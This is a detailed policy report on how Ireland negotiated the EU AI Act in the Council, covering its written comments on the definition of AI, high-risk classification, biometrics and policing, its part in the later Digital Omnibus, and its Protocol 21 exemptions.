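# Ireland's negotiating positions on the EU AI Act in the Council of the EU

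## How did Ireland take part in negotiating the AI Act?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and applies directly in the member states. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. National governments then negotiated the text for three years in the Council of the EU, at first with one another and later with the European Parliament, and adopted it on 21 May 2024. Ireland was one of the 27 governments involved. Several of the largest American technology companies ran their European business from Ireland and were among its biggest corporate taxpayers, so Irish officials were negotiating rules that would apply to them.

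### What the Act regulates

Most duties under the Act depend on what people use an AI system for. The Act bans some uses outright. Irish ministers gave the example of emotion recognition in the workplace when they welcomed the agreed text in the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Ministers welcome agreement on EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*. Live facial recognition by police in public places is also banned, with exceptions. High-risk systems, for instance in health, recruitment or law enforcement, may go on sale or into use only if they meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and testing. Lighter transparency duties are meant to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine or looking at a video that AI has generated or altered. The Act leaves most other systems unregulated.

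General-purpose AI models can perform many tasks, and other companies build them into their products. They fit this scheme badly because their makers cannot know how customers will use them. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment (2024) called them the exception in its note on the adopted law, since they are regulated according to how powerful a model is and whether it poses systemic risks. The Commission's proposal had no separate rules for them, and governments added a title on "general purpose AI systems" during the talks.

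The duties take effect in stages over 36 months, beginning with the bans after six months. Member states had 12 months to name the authorities that would enforce the law, and 24 months to open at least one regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies test AI under a regulator's supervision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to simplify the Act and delay parts of it.

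### How a government gets its wording into the text

Ireland could not have blocked the Act alone and, like other small states, had to persuade whoever was drafting it. Under the treaties, the Council can pass a law of this kind if at least 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, vote for it. Ireland has little more than 1 per cent of that population.

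The drafting happens in a working party (for the AI Act, the Telecoms Working Party), where national officials go through the text line by line. The government that holds the Council's rotating six-month Presidency writes successive "compromise texts", and the others respond in meetings and in writing. Written comments go in a standard table, where each government cites a provision, copies the current wording, proposes its own and gives its reasons. The Presidency reads the tables, talks to governments individually and redrafts. Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, prepares the decision for ministers, who then adopt a "general approach", the Council's mandate for talks with the Parliament.

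Those talks are called trilogues because the Commission takes part as the third institution. The Presidency represents all 27 governments in them. Ireland had no seat of its own, so it had to work through what its officials and ambassador told the Presidency between meetings.

### From proposal to adoption

Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment (DETE) began by asking for outside views in its *Consultation on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal* (2021), which ran from 30 June to 23 July. Telecommunications ministers first discussed the proposal at an informal remote meeting on 14 October, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States start discussions on artificial intelligence*, and governments had until 26 October to comment on the proposal's first 29 articles.

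According to the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), Slovenia, which then held the Presidency, redrafted only Articles 1 to 7 and three annexes and presented the result on 30 November 2021, and the working party examined it in detail on 11 January 2022. France, which had taken over the Presidency by then, rewrote the remaining articles and put forward the first complete compromise text on 17 June 2022.

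The Czech Presidency produced three more versions in under four months. It describes this work in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the cover note to the fourth compromise text. The Presidency held a debate on policy options on 5 July and used the outcome to draft the second text. The working party discussed the third on 22 and 29 September, and the Presidency then invited written comments on the points governments "felt most strongly about". It issued the fourth text on 19 October. The cover note lists the changes one at a time and often gives a reason. For example, "a certain level" of autonomy in the definition of AI became "elements" of autonomy for clarity. The note does not identify which government wanted which change. This limits how well Irish influence can be measured, because a change that matches an Irish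 comment may equally have been a response to another government's.

Ministers adopted the general approach on 6 December 2022. The Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022* (2022) reports unanimous support for the Czech text as a balanced compromise. The Council then waited for the Parliament, which settled its position on 14 June 2023, and the first trilogue took place the same day. Three more followed on 18 July, 2–3 October and 24 October. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a Presidency note to Coreper, reports that they settled some of the less controversial parts. The negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023.

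The member states unanimously endorsed the final text on 2 February 2024, as Irish Legal News' *Irish government welcomes milestone for AI Act* reported. The Parliament approved it in March, which Ireland's digital minister also welcomed, according to CPA Ireland's *AI legislation approved by European Parliament* (2024). After ministers formally adopted the law on 21 May, DETE expected it to enter into force the next month. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*.

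Every member state's government backed the AI Act in the votes of December 2022 and February 2024, whatever it had won or lost in the negotiations. Ireland's support therefore reveals very little about its own positions.

### Who acted for Ireland

DETE led for Ireland, and continued to lead when the work turned to putting the Act into effect. Three politicians held its senior post during the talks: Leo Varadkar until December 2022, Simon Coveney until April 2024, and Peter Burke from then on. The file sat closer to the department's minister of state for trade promotion, digital and company regulation. Dara Calleary took that junior post in August 2022 and credited his predecessor, Robert Troy, with the state of the department's AI work in an interview with Ciarán Galway, in *Digital Minister Dara Calleary TD*. In the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann Debate* (2023) of 12 October, Calleary counted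 influencing the AI Act among his priorities and described a new unit in DETE for digital technology and AI, which Coveney had ordered. (The Oireachtas is the Irish parliament and the Dáil its lower house.)

Ossian Smyth, a minister of state from neither of those offices, represented Ireland at the Telecoms Council that adopted the Act on 21 May 2024. He had been working on guidelines for AI in the public service. He was probably chosen because telecommunications belonged to a different Irish department.

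It is harder to tell who was behind the passages on police use of AI in Ireland's 2021 comments. Their references to vetting and to international expert groups suggest an author with operational knowledge, but nothing in the document identifies a department or police service. The justice authorities did have a formal stake, because Protocol 21 to the EU treaties lets Ireland decide case by case whether to opt into measures on justice and policing, as the Department of Justice's *Minister O'Callaghan secures government approval for the findings of the Review* (2025) describes. One result is that some of the Act's rules on biometric systems in policing do not bind Ireland, under a passage reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 40* page.

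### What ministers told the Dáil

Ireland stated its public position mostly in answers to parliamentary questions. In an answer in the Oireachtas record for 22 June 2023, eight days after the Parliament's vote, the government said it "very much welcomes" the Act and wants it "flexible and future proofed", so that it keeps protecting safety and fundamental rights while innovation continues. European Movement Ireland, an association that promotes ties with the EU, attributes those words to Calleary. He also backed measures to help ensure a level playing field in Europe, and said officials were studying the Parliament's text and consulting stakeholders to refine Ireland's position. In an answer in the Oireachtas (2023) record for 29 June, the government added that the first trilogue had already shown that agreeing on a definition of AI would be among the harder points, but it did not give Ireland's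 preferred definition.

The fullest account of Ireland's part in the negotiations is an answer in the Oireachtas record from 7 November 2023. According to the answer, Ireland had been active "at all levels", especially in preparing the four trilogues held by then. Telecoms ministers had met informally in León on 23–24 October to seek shared positions on issues including the definition of high-risk cases and the governance of AI. Ireland's own position, according to the same answer, was based on the principles of the national AI strategy, "AI – Here for Good", and took account of views stakeholders had expressed during the talks.

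DETE published that strategy in July 2021, three months after the Commission's proposal and in the same month that its consultation closed. It has three principles: a human-centric approach to applying AI, openness to new innovations, and good governance that builds trust. In another answer in the Oireachtas (2023) record for 29 June, a minister said the strategy favours a regulatory framework that "avoids setting unnecessary barriers to responsible innovation". According to the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's August 2023 progress report, *AI – Here for Good*, one of the strategy's eight strands covers governance and aims for an "agile and appropriate" regulatory environment built from law, ethics, and standards and certification. The actions in this strand include active participation by DETE in the EU talks, a study of regulatory sandboxes, tools to help businesses assess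 whether their AI systems are trustworthy, and advocacy of a human-rights-based approach in international bodies.

These principles fit almost any position on a particular article. An official could cite them to support either a wide or a narrow ban on facial recognition. The answer also referred to stakeholders without naming them or reporting what they wanted. DETE could draw on the 2021 consultation and a standing business forum. The Oireachtas Library & Research Service's *The National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy in a European context* (2021) describes the forum, then still being planned, as a board chaired by the minister of state. Irish and multinational firms sat on it from May 2022, but its stated task was to speed up the use of AI in industry, not to advise on the Act.

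In his November answer, Calleary also repeated the progress report's statement that the Act would regulate the use of AI and not the technology. He did not mention general-purpose models, which the negotiators were then arguing over and which became the exception to that statement.

### The written record and its gaps

Ireland's requests are recorded in the comments it sent to the other governments, and two sets of these are public. The earlier set is in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a table dated 18 November 2021 that puts Irish, Hungarian and French comments beside the Commission's proposal. The German publisher Table.Media hosts a copy. In many places, the word "DELETED" appears where a government's comment would be. A companion table with comments from seventeen governments, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence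 Act* (2021), is stamped as made partially accessible to the public on 25 January 2022, so the Council most likely withheld the deleted passages when it released the papers. The deletions do not show whose comments they replaced, so some may have been Irish.

Article 5(3) of the proposal required a judge or an independent authority to approve each police use of live biometric identification in advance. Beside it, the 2021 table has a heading for an Irish comment but no text underneath, not even the word "DELETED" that appears in other gaps. This could be a redaction marked differently or an empty entry, so it is not evidence that Ireland objected to prior approval or that it had no view.

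The later set of Irish comments appears in full in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) working paper of 4 October. Ireland was commenting on the first part of the third compromise text, which covered Articles 1 to 29, but all six of its entries concern recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. The Czech Presidency had asked for strong points only, so the entries are a fair guide to Irish officials' remaining concerns about that part of the text. They do not show that Ireland was content with everything else.

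The largest gap in the record is Ireland's comments on Articles 30 to 85, which covered sandboxes, the European AI Board, market surveillance and fines, and so affected which country's regulator a company would answer to. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) table of 11 February collects comments on these articles and lists Ireland among 21 governments on its cover. The copy on the website of EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, has no machine-readable text after the cover page, and no other copy has been found. No Irish paper has been found on the second part of the third compromise text either, which included the new title on general-purpose AI. Belgium's comments on that part are public, in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) working paper of 10 October, so at least one government sent comments, but Ireland may not have.

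Irish law requires departments to send the relevant parliamentary committee an information note on each European legislative proposal, as the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Report to the Oireachtas under Section 2(5)* page explains. The department's note on the AI Act might have helped, but it has not been found either.

No Irish document from the 2023 trilogues has become public. The papers available from that stage come from the Presidency, such as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note to the delegations dated eight days before the second trilogue. It is marked LIMITE, which restricts circulation to governments and EU institutions, but the marking cannot fully explain the gap, because the Irish comments of 2022 carry it too and are public. It is more likely that governments gave the Presidency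 some of their answers orally, in the working party and in Coreper, and that nobody has obtained the written ones. The law favours disclosure. The European Ombudsman has reminded the institutions that they must give full effect to EU case law on access to legislative documents, and *Briefing on transparency in trilogues*, by the environmental law group ClientEarth, cites several rulings in which the Court of Justice found refusals of trilogue documents unlawful. The briefing adds that secrecy about their positions makes it easier for governments to go back on a deal afterwards. Until someone requests any Irish documents and the institution releases them, the evidence for Ireland's position in the last six months of bargaining is what its ministers told the Dáil.

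## What did Ireland ask for to protect innovation and limit the regulatory burden?

In October 2020, while the Commission was still preparing its proposal for AI regulation, Ireland and thirteen other governments issued a joint position paper, *Innovative and Trustworthy AI: Two Sides of the Same Coin*. The other signatories were Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. Robert Troy, then minister of state for digital policy at DETE, signed for Ireland.

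The ministers accepted that legislation was coming and concentrated on keeping it narrow. They wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule". They argued that using only a system's sector and application to decide whether it posed a serious risk would cover too much AI and limit the list to uses already known. They wanted regulators to consider the severity and likelihood of harm as well. New requirements, in their view, should not duplicate existing ones, such as those in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. To supplement the law, the ministers favoured self-regulation, technical standards and a voluntary European label to show buyers which systems to trust.

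Ireland's own views are clearer in a submission it made alone, four months before the paper signed by fourteen ministers. *Ireland’s National Submission to the Public Consultation on the EU White Paper* (2020) was the response of the Department of Business, Enterprise and Innovation, later renamed DETE, to the Commission's consultation document on AI. The department was blunter than the fourteen ministers. It saw no "compelling case" for the amount of regulation the Commission had suggested, since too few AI products had reached the market to provide evidence of risk. It wanted the Commission to finish cataloguing existing law before adding to it, and to rely more on sandboxes. It also warned that the United Kingdom, now outside the EU, would compete for AI start-ups with lighter rules.

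The same submission asked for more regulation in some areas. The White Paper would have treated a system as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were risky. Ireland objected that this would miss dangerous uses in sectors considered safe, so it wanted systems classified by use alone. The joint paper also criticised relying on sectors, but on the grounds that it would cover too much. Ireland also wanted the law to class the delivery and moderation of online content by AI as high-risk, which neither the Commission's proposal nor the final Act did. It doubted the value of a label, which risked being "semantically empty" without agreed standards. Troy nevertheless signed the joint paper, which recommended a label, so not everything in that paper was an Irish priority.

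### The 2021 comments

Once the Commission published its proposal, Irish officials could object to specific wording. Their comments are in the Council of the EU's November 2021 table.

Ireland's requests began with the definition of AI. Draft Article 3(1) covered software that generates outputs such as predictions or decisions, for objectives set by people, using any technique in Annex I. That annex listed machine learning, but also logic-based systems, statistical approaches and "search and optimization methods", which much ordinary business software uses. Ireland feared that the law would catch automated processes involving no real AI, burden the companies using them and hamper innovation. It suggested a definition that treated trained models and "task-oriented knowledge" as fundamental, but did not propose new wording. Its 2020 submission had already distinguished machine learning from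 "mere programming" because developers train the machine on data instead of writing out each step.

Draft Article 6(2) made every system listed in Annex III high-risk. The annex had eight areas, including education, employment and policing, with a few uses under each. Ireland thought this method could still sweep in products with little or no risk. It offered two remedies: an exhaustive list of possible uses with the risk class of each, or a questionnaire in the form of a flowchart, which a company could follow to work out its own class. (Ireland objected separately to one entry in the annex, on crime analytics.)

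In two comments, Ireland questioned standards that it thought developers and users could not meet. Draft Article 10(3) required the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete". Ireland pointed out that developers often receive data from the client who commissions the system, who may have gathered it from several sources. Text written in everyday language is especially hard to clean. Ireland wanted the law to suggest mitigating steps for developers who have to use such data as they receive it. Draft Article 14(4) required the people overseeing a system to be able to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations. Ireland doubted this was feasible in new or geographically wider markets, and asked for flexibility and a clear division of duties between producers, distributors and deployers.

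Draft Article 5(1)(a) banned AI that used subliminal techniques to "materially distort" someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Ireland wanted a further qualification to distinguish such distortion from the persuasive suggestions and advertising already common on the web. Few advertisements would have been banned anyway, because the ban required both a subliminal technique and likely harm. The request was mainly about legal certainty, but it also marks a change of emphasis from 2020, when the same department wanted the EU to give priority to dealing with AI that targets consumers "in a malign way" to sell them things.

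Ireland made some smaller suggestions that would have added paperwork, such as having technical documentation cover hardware as well as software versions. It also thought a mandatory registry of high-risk systems might help, because authorities could not otherwise track every modified version on the market. The Commission had already proposed a registration duty, which Ireland was therefore supporting even though companies might have preferred to see it dropped. Ireland's most detailed complaint about burden was that a provider might have to deal with authorities in all 27 member states, contrary to the spirit of the country-of-origin principle.

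### The gaps Ireland pointed out in 2022

By the autumn of 2022 the Czech Presidency had narrowed the definition, and Ireland's concern had also changed. Three of the six entries in the Council of the EU's *IE comments on 1st part of 3rd compromise proposal* (2022) concern biometrics and identity checks. In two others, Ireland warns that the new text would let risky systems through.

Ireland's first warning was about a sentence in recital 6, under which a system using "rules defined solely by natural persons" to carry out operations automatically would not count as AI. This addressed the worry about ordinary automation, but Ireland objected that people can write down rules that an algorithm has found. It gave the example of the decision tree, a simple kind of machine learning that sorts cases through a series of questions.

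Suppose a bank wants to automate its loan decisions. It gives an algorithm the records of 50,000 past loans. The algorithm finds the question that best separates borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted, then finds the next best question within each group. It might find that applicants earning under €31,400 who have spent less than two years in their job default most often. An analyst reviews the result, rounds the income threshold to €30,000, deletes a branch that makes no commercial sense and adds an exception for existing customers. A programmer then types the rules into the bank's ordinary software.

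The finished program contains a list of if-then rules and no trained model. The bank could argue that its analyst defined the rules and that the program is therefore not AI. Annex III lists credit scoring as high-risk, so if the argument succeeded, the bank would escape the duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight, even though the rules might still reproduce any unfair pattern in the old loans. Ireland conceded that the word "solely" might defeat the argument in principle, since the algorithm supplied most of the rules' content, but it still thought companies could circumvent the law this way. An inspector looking only at the finished rules would struggle to tell which thresholds came from the data and which from the analyst.

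This is consistent with Ireland's 2021 position, because a decision tree is a trained model and Ireland had wanted trained models at the centre of the definition. In both years, Ireland wanted to include software whose rules came from data and exclude software whose rules people had written.

Ireland's second warning was about systems that keep learning after sale. A high-risk system that is substantially changed must normally pass a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Recital 66 made an exception for changes a system makes to itself, if the provider had determined them in advance and the original assessment had covered them. Ireland asked what would happen if users fed such a system wrong examples. A recruitment tool that learns from managers' choices, for instance, could pick up the managers' prejudices. Ireland thought this "certainly" called for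 a new assessment, which would mean more work for providers. It had accepted as early as 2020 that machine-learning systems may need repeated assessment over their lifetime.

In the remaining entry, Ireland asked for clarification of the wording of Recital 44a, under which developers were to have "due regard" to a system's full life cycle when applying the principle of data minimisation. That principle is the GDPR rule against holding more personal data than necessary.

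### What the final Act contains

| Ireland's request | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep ordinary automation out of the definition | Article 3(1) covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs; recital 12 excludes rules that people alone have defined | Met |
| Classify risk more precisely, with a list of uses or a flowchart | Article 6(3) exempts some systems in Annex III; Article 6(5) requires a list of examples from the Commission, but no flowchart | Partly met |
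| Relax "free of errors and complete" and suggest steps for raw data | Article 10(3) adds "to the best extent possible" but no special steps for raw data | Partly met |
| Relax "fully understand" | Article 14(4) requires overseers to be able to "properly understand" a system, as appropriate and proportionate | Met |
| Separate manipulation from ordinary advertising | Article 5(1)(a) requires impaired decision-making and significant harm; recital 29 protects lawful advertising practices | Met |
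| Close the decision-tree gap | Recital 12 keeps the exclusion for rules defined "solely" by people | Not met |
| Reassess systems that users have taught badly | Recital 128 keeps the exception for changes planned in advance | Not met |

Ireland's requests to relax requirements were all at least partly successful, but both of its warnings about gaps failed. The warnings may have failed partly because Ireland raised them in October 2022, two months before ministers adopted the general approach, and offered no replacement wording for either. But the other requests may have succeeded simply because most other governments already wanted the same changes.

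Some results are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that a listed system is not high-risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that judgment and register the system, and it cannot use the exemption for a system that profiles people. This is close to the self-classification Ireland wanted, though the Commission's examples will be illustrative, not exhaustive. The manipulation ban gained the qualifications Ireland sought, but it was also broadened to cover deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones.

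The bank in the loan example would also have a weaker case under the final text than under the 2022 draft. Recital 12 counts learning from data while a system is being built as a form of inference, so a regulator could call the program AI because its rules were learned from data. The bank would answer that the running program infers nothing, and the Act does not expressly settle the point. Other duties partly cover badly taught systems. Article 15 requires providers to limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning, and providers must also monitor their products after sale. Neither duty automatically triggers the new assessment Ireland asked for.

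Other governments had made several of the same requests. The Council of the EU's *Consolidated table of comments* (2021) collects the views of seventeen of them. The Netherlands warned that the broad definition of AI, long list of techniques and wide high-risk areas could together regulate minimal-risk algorithms, overburden small companies and stifle innovation. It also wanted a clearer division of responsibilities among organisations and guidance in the form of "tools, roadmaps or checklists", much like Ireland's flowchart. Denmark, which had led the 2020 joint paper, repeated its "same coin" phrase and put the law's scope and the definition of AI first. The Czech Republic, which later drafted the general approach, went further than Ireland and doubted whether the EU needed a single law for all sectors.

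The Dutch comments would therefore explain the narrower definition and the guidance on high-risk systems just as well as the Irish comments do. The definition may also have come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, since the final wording closely follows the OECD's own definition.

There is better evidence of influence for France than for Ireland, because French wording can be traced to a later draft. In 2021 France proposed that developers interpret data minimisation "with consideration for the full life cycle of the system". Recital 44a of the 2022 text, which Ireland found unclear, contained nearly the same phrase, though the final Act replaced that sentence with a broader statement on data protection. Ireland drafted replacement text in only one place in its 2021 comments, a provision on the representatives that foreign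 companies appoint in the EU. It asked for documents in a language the authority could easily understand. It also left out the authority's access to the system's automatic logs, without giving a reason, but the final Act kept that access.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025 because technical standards were late and companies would have had to meet the high-risk rules without them. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects comments that 21 governments, including Ireland's, had made by the end of February 2026.

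To limit the regulatory burden, Ireland mainly asked for extensions with fixed dates, which it called "essential" for legal certainty. The Presidency's text already included fixed dates, and Denmark also supported them. Ireland also asked for consultation with the banking sector if the August 2027 deadline proved unfeasible there, and for a separate definition of "financial institution", which could be a list of the laws that apply to such institutions.

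Ireland also sought more time for member states to name their supervisory authorities, which would have helped governments more than companies. The deadline was August 2025. Germany had suggested extending it, and Ireland asked the others to consider either an extension or a standstill period before the Commission could begin infringement proceedings, the legal action it takes against member states that fail to apply EU law. The compromise text also shifted responsibility for AI literacy, the training of staff who work with AI, from companies to governments and the Commission. Estonia opposed the shift, while Ireland asked only for guidance on what it would mean for member states and their market surveillance authorities.

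Ireland also supported one new restriction, Spain's proposal to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Ireland asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Finland did not want to add prohibitions that might delay the law, and Belgium supported the aim but did not want a delay.

Council and Parliament negotiators reached a deal on 6 May 2026, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed it a week later. The agreed text, in the Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026), includes the ban, which covers systems intended to produce such material and systems that foreseeably produce it because their providers have not taken reasonable precautions. The text also keeps a softer literacy duty for companies, which must support the development of their staff's skills instead of ensuring a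 set level.

Two other changes resemble requests Ireland had made years earlier. The negotiators narrowed the term "safety component", which helps decide which products count as high-risk, to exclude AI used only for convenience or efficiency. They also let the Commission limit the Act's requirements where product safety law already gives equivalent protection, in line with the 2020 joint paper's call to avoid overlapping rules.

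Irish ministers welcomed the deal in the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Provisional agreement reached on the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Peter Burke, the senior minister, said it simplified the Act while keeping "clear and predictable safeguards", and linked fewer barriers to investment with growth. Niamh Smyth, the minister of state for AI, called Ireland "a strong and determined advocate" of the new ban, alongside other member states. Ireland's written comments from February plainly support the ban, which is consistent with her account of at least the direction of Ireland's position.

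Ireland had no negotiating left to do on the AI Omnibus when it took over the Council Presidency on 1 July, because the Council had given its final approval on 29 June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that day. The law was signed on 8 July, published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It includes the fixed dates Ireland wanted, and the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned.

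Ireland did handle the companion proposal, a second Digital Omnibus that amends the GDPR and other data laws. That proposal does not change the AI Act, but it affects how companies may train AI. The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) describes an Irish Presidency draft that the privacy group noyb obtained in September 2026. The draft would have let companies train and run AI on personal data without consent, on the basis of their own "legitimate interest". Governments had removed a clause on this from the main text in June, and Ireland put it back. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, told the newspaper that the draft went further than the Commission's own proposal.

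A Presidency draft is weaker evidence of a national position than a written comment, because the Presidency has to find terms that enough governments will accept. Germany and other large member states informally supported the idea, according to The Brussels Times. Still, Ireland wrote the draft and chose to restore a clause that the others had taken out. The Council agreed its position on 21 October. Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that this position would open up personal data for AI training. But the governments kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and negotiations with the Parliament were next.

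## What did Ireland want on biometric identification and policing?

Irish officials mainly wanted to keep the AI Act from disrupting systems that the police and other public bodies already used. Most of their comments concern searches and analysis done in an office rather than live cameras in the street. In the comments that survive, they never asked for a weaker ban on live facial recognition.

### The rule in the 2021 draft

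Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The Commission's proposal, reproduced in the Council of the EU's 2021 table, distinguished "real-time" identification, in which capture, comparison and identification all happen without significant delay, from slower identification. The draft banned police from using real-time identification in places open to the public unless it was strictly necessary to search for specific victims of crime, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious cases. Police needed approval from a judge or an independent authority, but in urgent cases they could start before getting it. The exceptions applied only in countries that had passed a law allowing them.

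All other remote identification counted as "post", such as an officer comparing last week's camera footage with a database of photographs. The draft allowed this without a judge's approval but classed the systems as high-risk. Two people had to confirm any match, live or post, before anyone acted on it.

### Crime analytics and the definition of law enforcement

The draft defined a law enforcement authority as a public authority competent to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, or another body that national law entrusts with such powers. Ireland wrote in 2021 that the definition must take account of uses beyond traditional police and security forces, in the wider public sector and parts of the private sector. It did not say which bodies it meant. A wider definition would have brought more organisations under the ban on live identification, but also under its exceptions, so the comment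 does not show whether Ireland wanted more regulation or less. The final Act barely changes the definition of the authorities, but it extends "law enforcement" to activities carried out on their behalf, which partly addresses Ireland's point.

Ireland objected much more strongly to the treatment of "crime analytics". Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, included systems that let police search large data sets about people for unknown patterns or hidden relationships. For example, detectives investigating an invoice fraud might use software to search millions of bank transfers, phone records and company filings, and find that the directors of forty apparently unconnected companies share three phone numbers. That software would have had to meet all the high-risk requirements under the draft, even though it made no judgment about anyone's guilt.

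Ireland called the entry a "major concern" for investigations of cybercrime and economic crime, and for vetting. It grouped this entry with those on assessing individuals' risk of offending, detecting deepfakes and evaluating evidence. It argued that together these entries would discourage work with international expert groups on the responsible use of AI by police, and hinder tools that forces were developing themselves.

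The Council dropped crime analytics and deepfake detection from the high-risk list in its general approach, and neither is in the final Annex III. Point 6 still covers tools that assess a person's risk of offending, profile people during an investigation or evaluate the reliability of evidence, so the fraud software would fall outside the high-risk category only if it did none of these. Recital 59 also excludes administrative analysis by tax, customs and financial intelligence units from that category. The deletion is the clearest match between an Irish request on policing and the final law, but the public record does not show which governments asked for it, and police forces across the EU had similar reasons to want it.

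### The 2022 comments on biometrics

A year later, in the Council of the EU's October 2022 paper, Ireland complained that "real-time" was so loosely worded that it could cover ordinary searches, since any computer system works in real time in the sense that it responds as soon as it receives an input. Ireland also asked whether "capturing" biometric data meant taking a photograph or the later step in which software extracts identifying features from it.

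The difference matters when an officer uploads a year-old photograph and gets a match two seconds later. If capturing means taking the photograph, the match comes a year after capture and the search is "post". If it means extracting the features, capture, comparison and identification all happen within two seconds, and the search looks like real-time identification. Ireland did not want the law to interrupt back-office processes "already in place".

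The final Act does not define "capturing", but recital 17 settles this example. Real-time systems use live or near-live material, while post systems use pictures or footage that existed before the search. The Commission's original draft already contained nearly the same sentences, so this wording cannot be attributed to Ireland.

Ireland was also concerned about recital 19, which said that police, border and asylum authorities could still carry out identity checks "in the presence of the person". Ireland read this as restricting checks made without the person there, such as vetting and reference searches, and wanted the wording deleted. Recital 33 of the final Act keeps the wording and adds that officers may use information systems, without prior authorisation under the Act, to identify someone who refuses or is unable to prove who they are during a check. Keeping the wording probably made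 little practical difference to Ireland, because the sentence protects one kind of check without banning others, and a vetting search in an office is not live identification in a public place.

Ireland also objected to the two-person rule. It thought the drafters meant facial recognition, but the recital referred to biometric identification in general and so might also cover DNA profiles, fingerprints and iris or retina scans. Ireland pointed out that ordinary users are not experts and could not check how such a system works internally or do the matching by hand without a significant burden.

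Article 14(5) of the final Act keeps the rule and requires both people to have the necessary competence, training and authority, but it makes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where applying the rule would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception was in the general approach two months after Ireland's comment, so the comment may have contributed to it. The rule also covers only remote identification, which takes place without the person's active involvement, so it probably doesn't apply to comparing fingerprints taken from a suspect in custody. It is less clear whether it applies to fingerprints left at a crime scene, because the person who left them takes no part in the comparison and recital 17 applies to any type of biometric data.

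### Protocol 21 and recital 40

Whether Protocol 21 exempts Ireland from a policing rule in the AI Act depends on the rule's legal basis, meaning the treaty article that allows the EU to make it. For most of the Act this is Article 114 of one of the EU's two main treaties, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). That article allows common rules for the single market, and the parts of the Act that rest on it bind Ireland like any other member state. The restrictions on police use of biometrics and crime prediction concern personal data, so the legislators based them on Article 16 TFEU, which covers data protection.

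Article 6a of the Protocol limits when rules based on Article 16 bind Ireland. They do not bind it where they govern a member state's handling of personal data in police cooperation or judicial cooperation in criminal matters, unless Ireland has joined a form of cooperation that requires compliance with them. Recital 40, on the European Commission's page, applies this condition to:

- Article 5(1)(d), the ban on predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
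- Article 5(1)(g), the ban on using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race or political opinions, as far as it applies to police and judicial cooperation
- Article 5(1)(h), the ban on real-time identification by police in public places
- Article 5(2) to (6), the safeguards for exceptions to that ban, including prior approval
- Article 26(10), the authorisation rule for post identification in criminal investigations

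Ireland almost certainly did not negotiate for this exemption. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already contained a recital exempting Ireland from the ban on live identification on the same grounds, before governments had begun to negotiate. The list of rules covered by the exemption grew as negotiators added more rules based on Article 16. Denmark has its own exemption under a separate protocol, and the EU's 2016 directive on data protection in policing has a very similar recital about Ireland.

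Ireland also could not have opted in to these rules directly. The Protocol's opt-in applies to measures proposed under Title V of the TFEU, which covers borders, justice and policing. Ireland's justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, explained this to the Dáil when he asked it to approve joining a scheme to share vehicle data with the United Kingdom (transcript in Videoparlament, *Jim O'Callaghan*). The AI Act is not based on Title V, and Article 6a has no opt-in procedure of its own. Ireland can come under the rules indirectly, by joining police cooperation that requires compliance with them, or it can write equivalent rules into Irish law.

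*Ireland's AI Act Exemptions*, by the law firm William Fry, interprets the exemption broadly, concluding that Irish authorities may regulate biometric systems in criminal investigations without EU-level restrictions, though still subject to data protection law and fundamental rights. That conclusion does not address the condition in Article 6a about cooperation that Ireland has joined.

### Ireland's facial-recognition law

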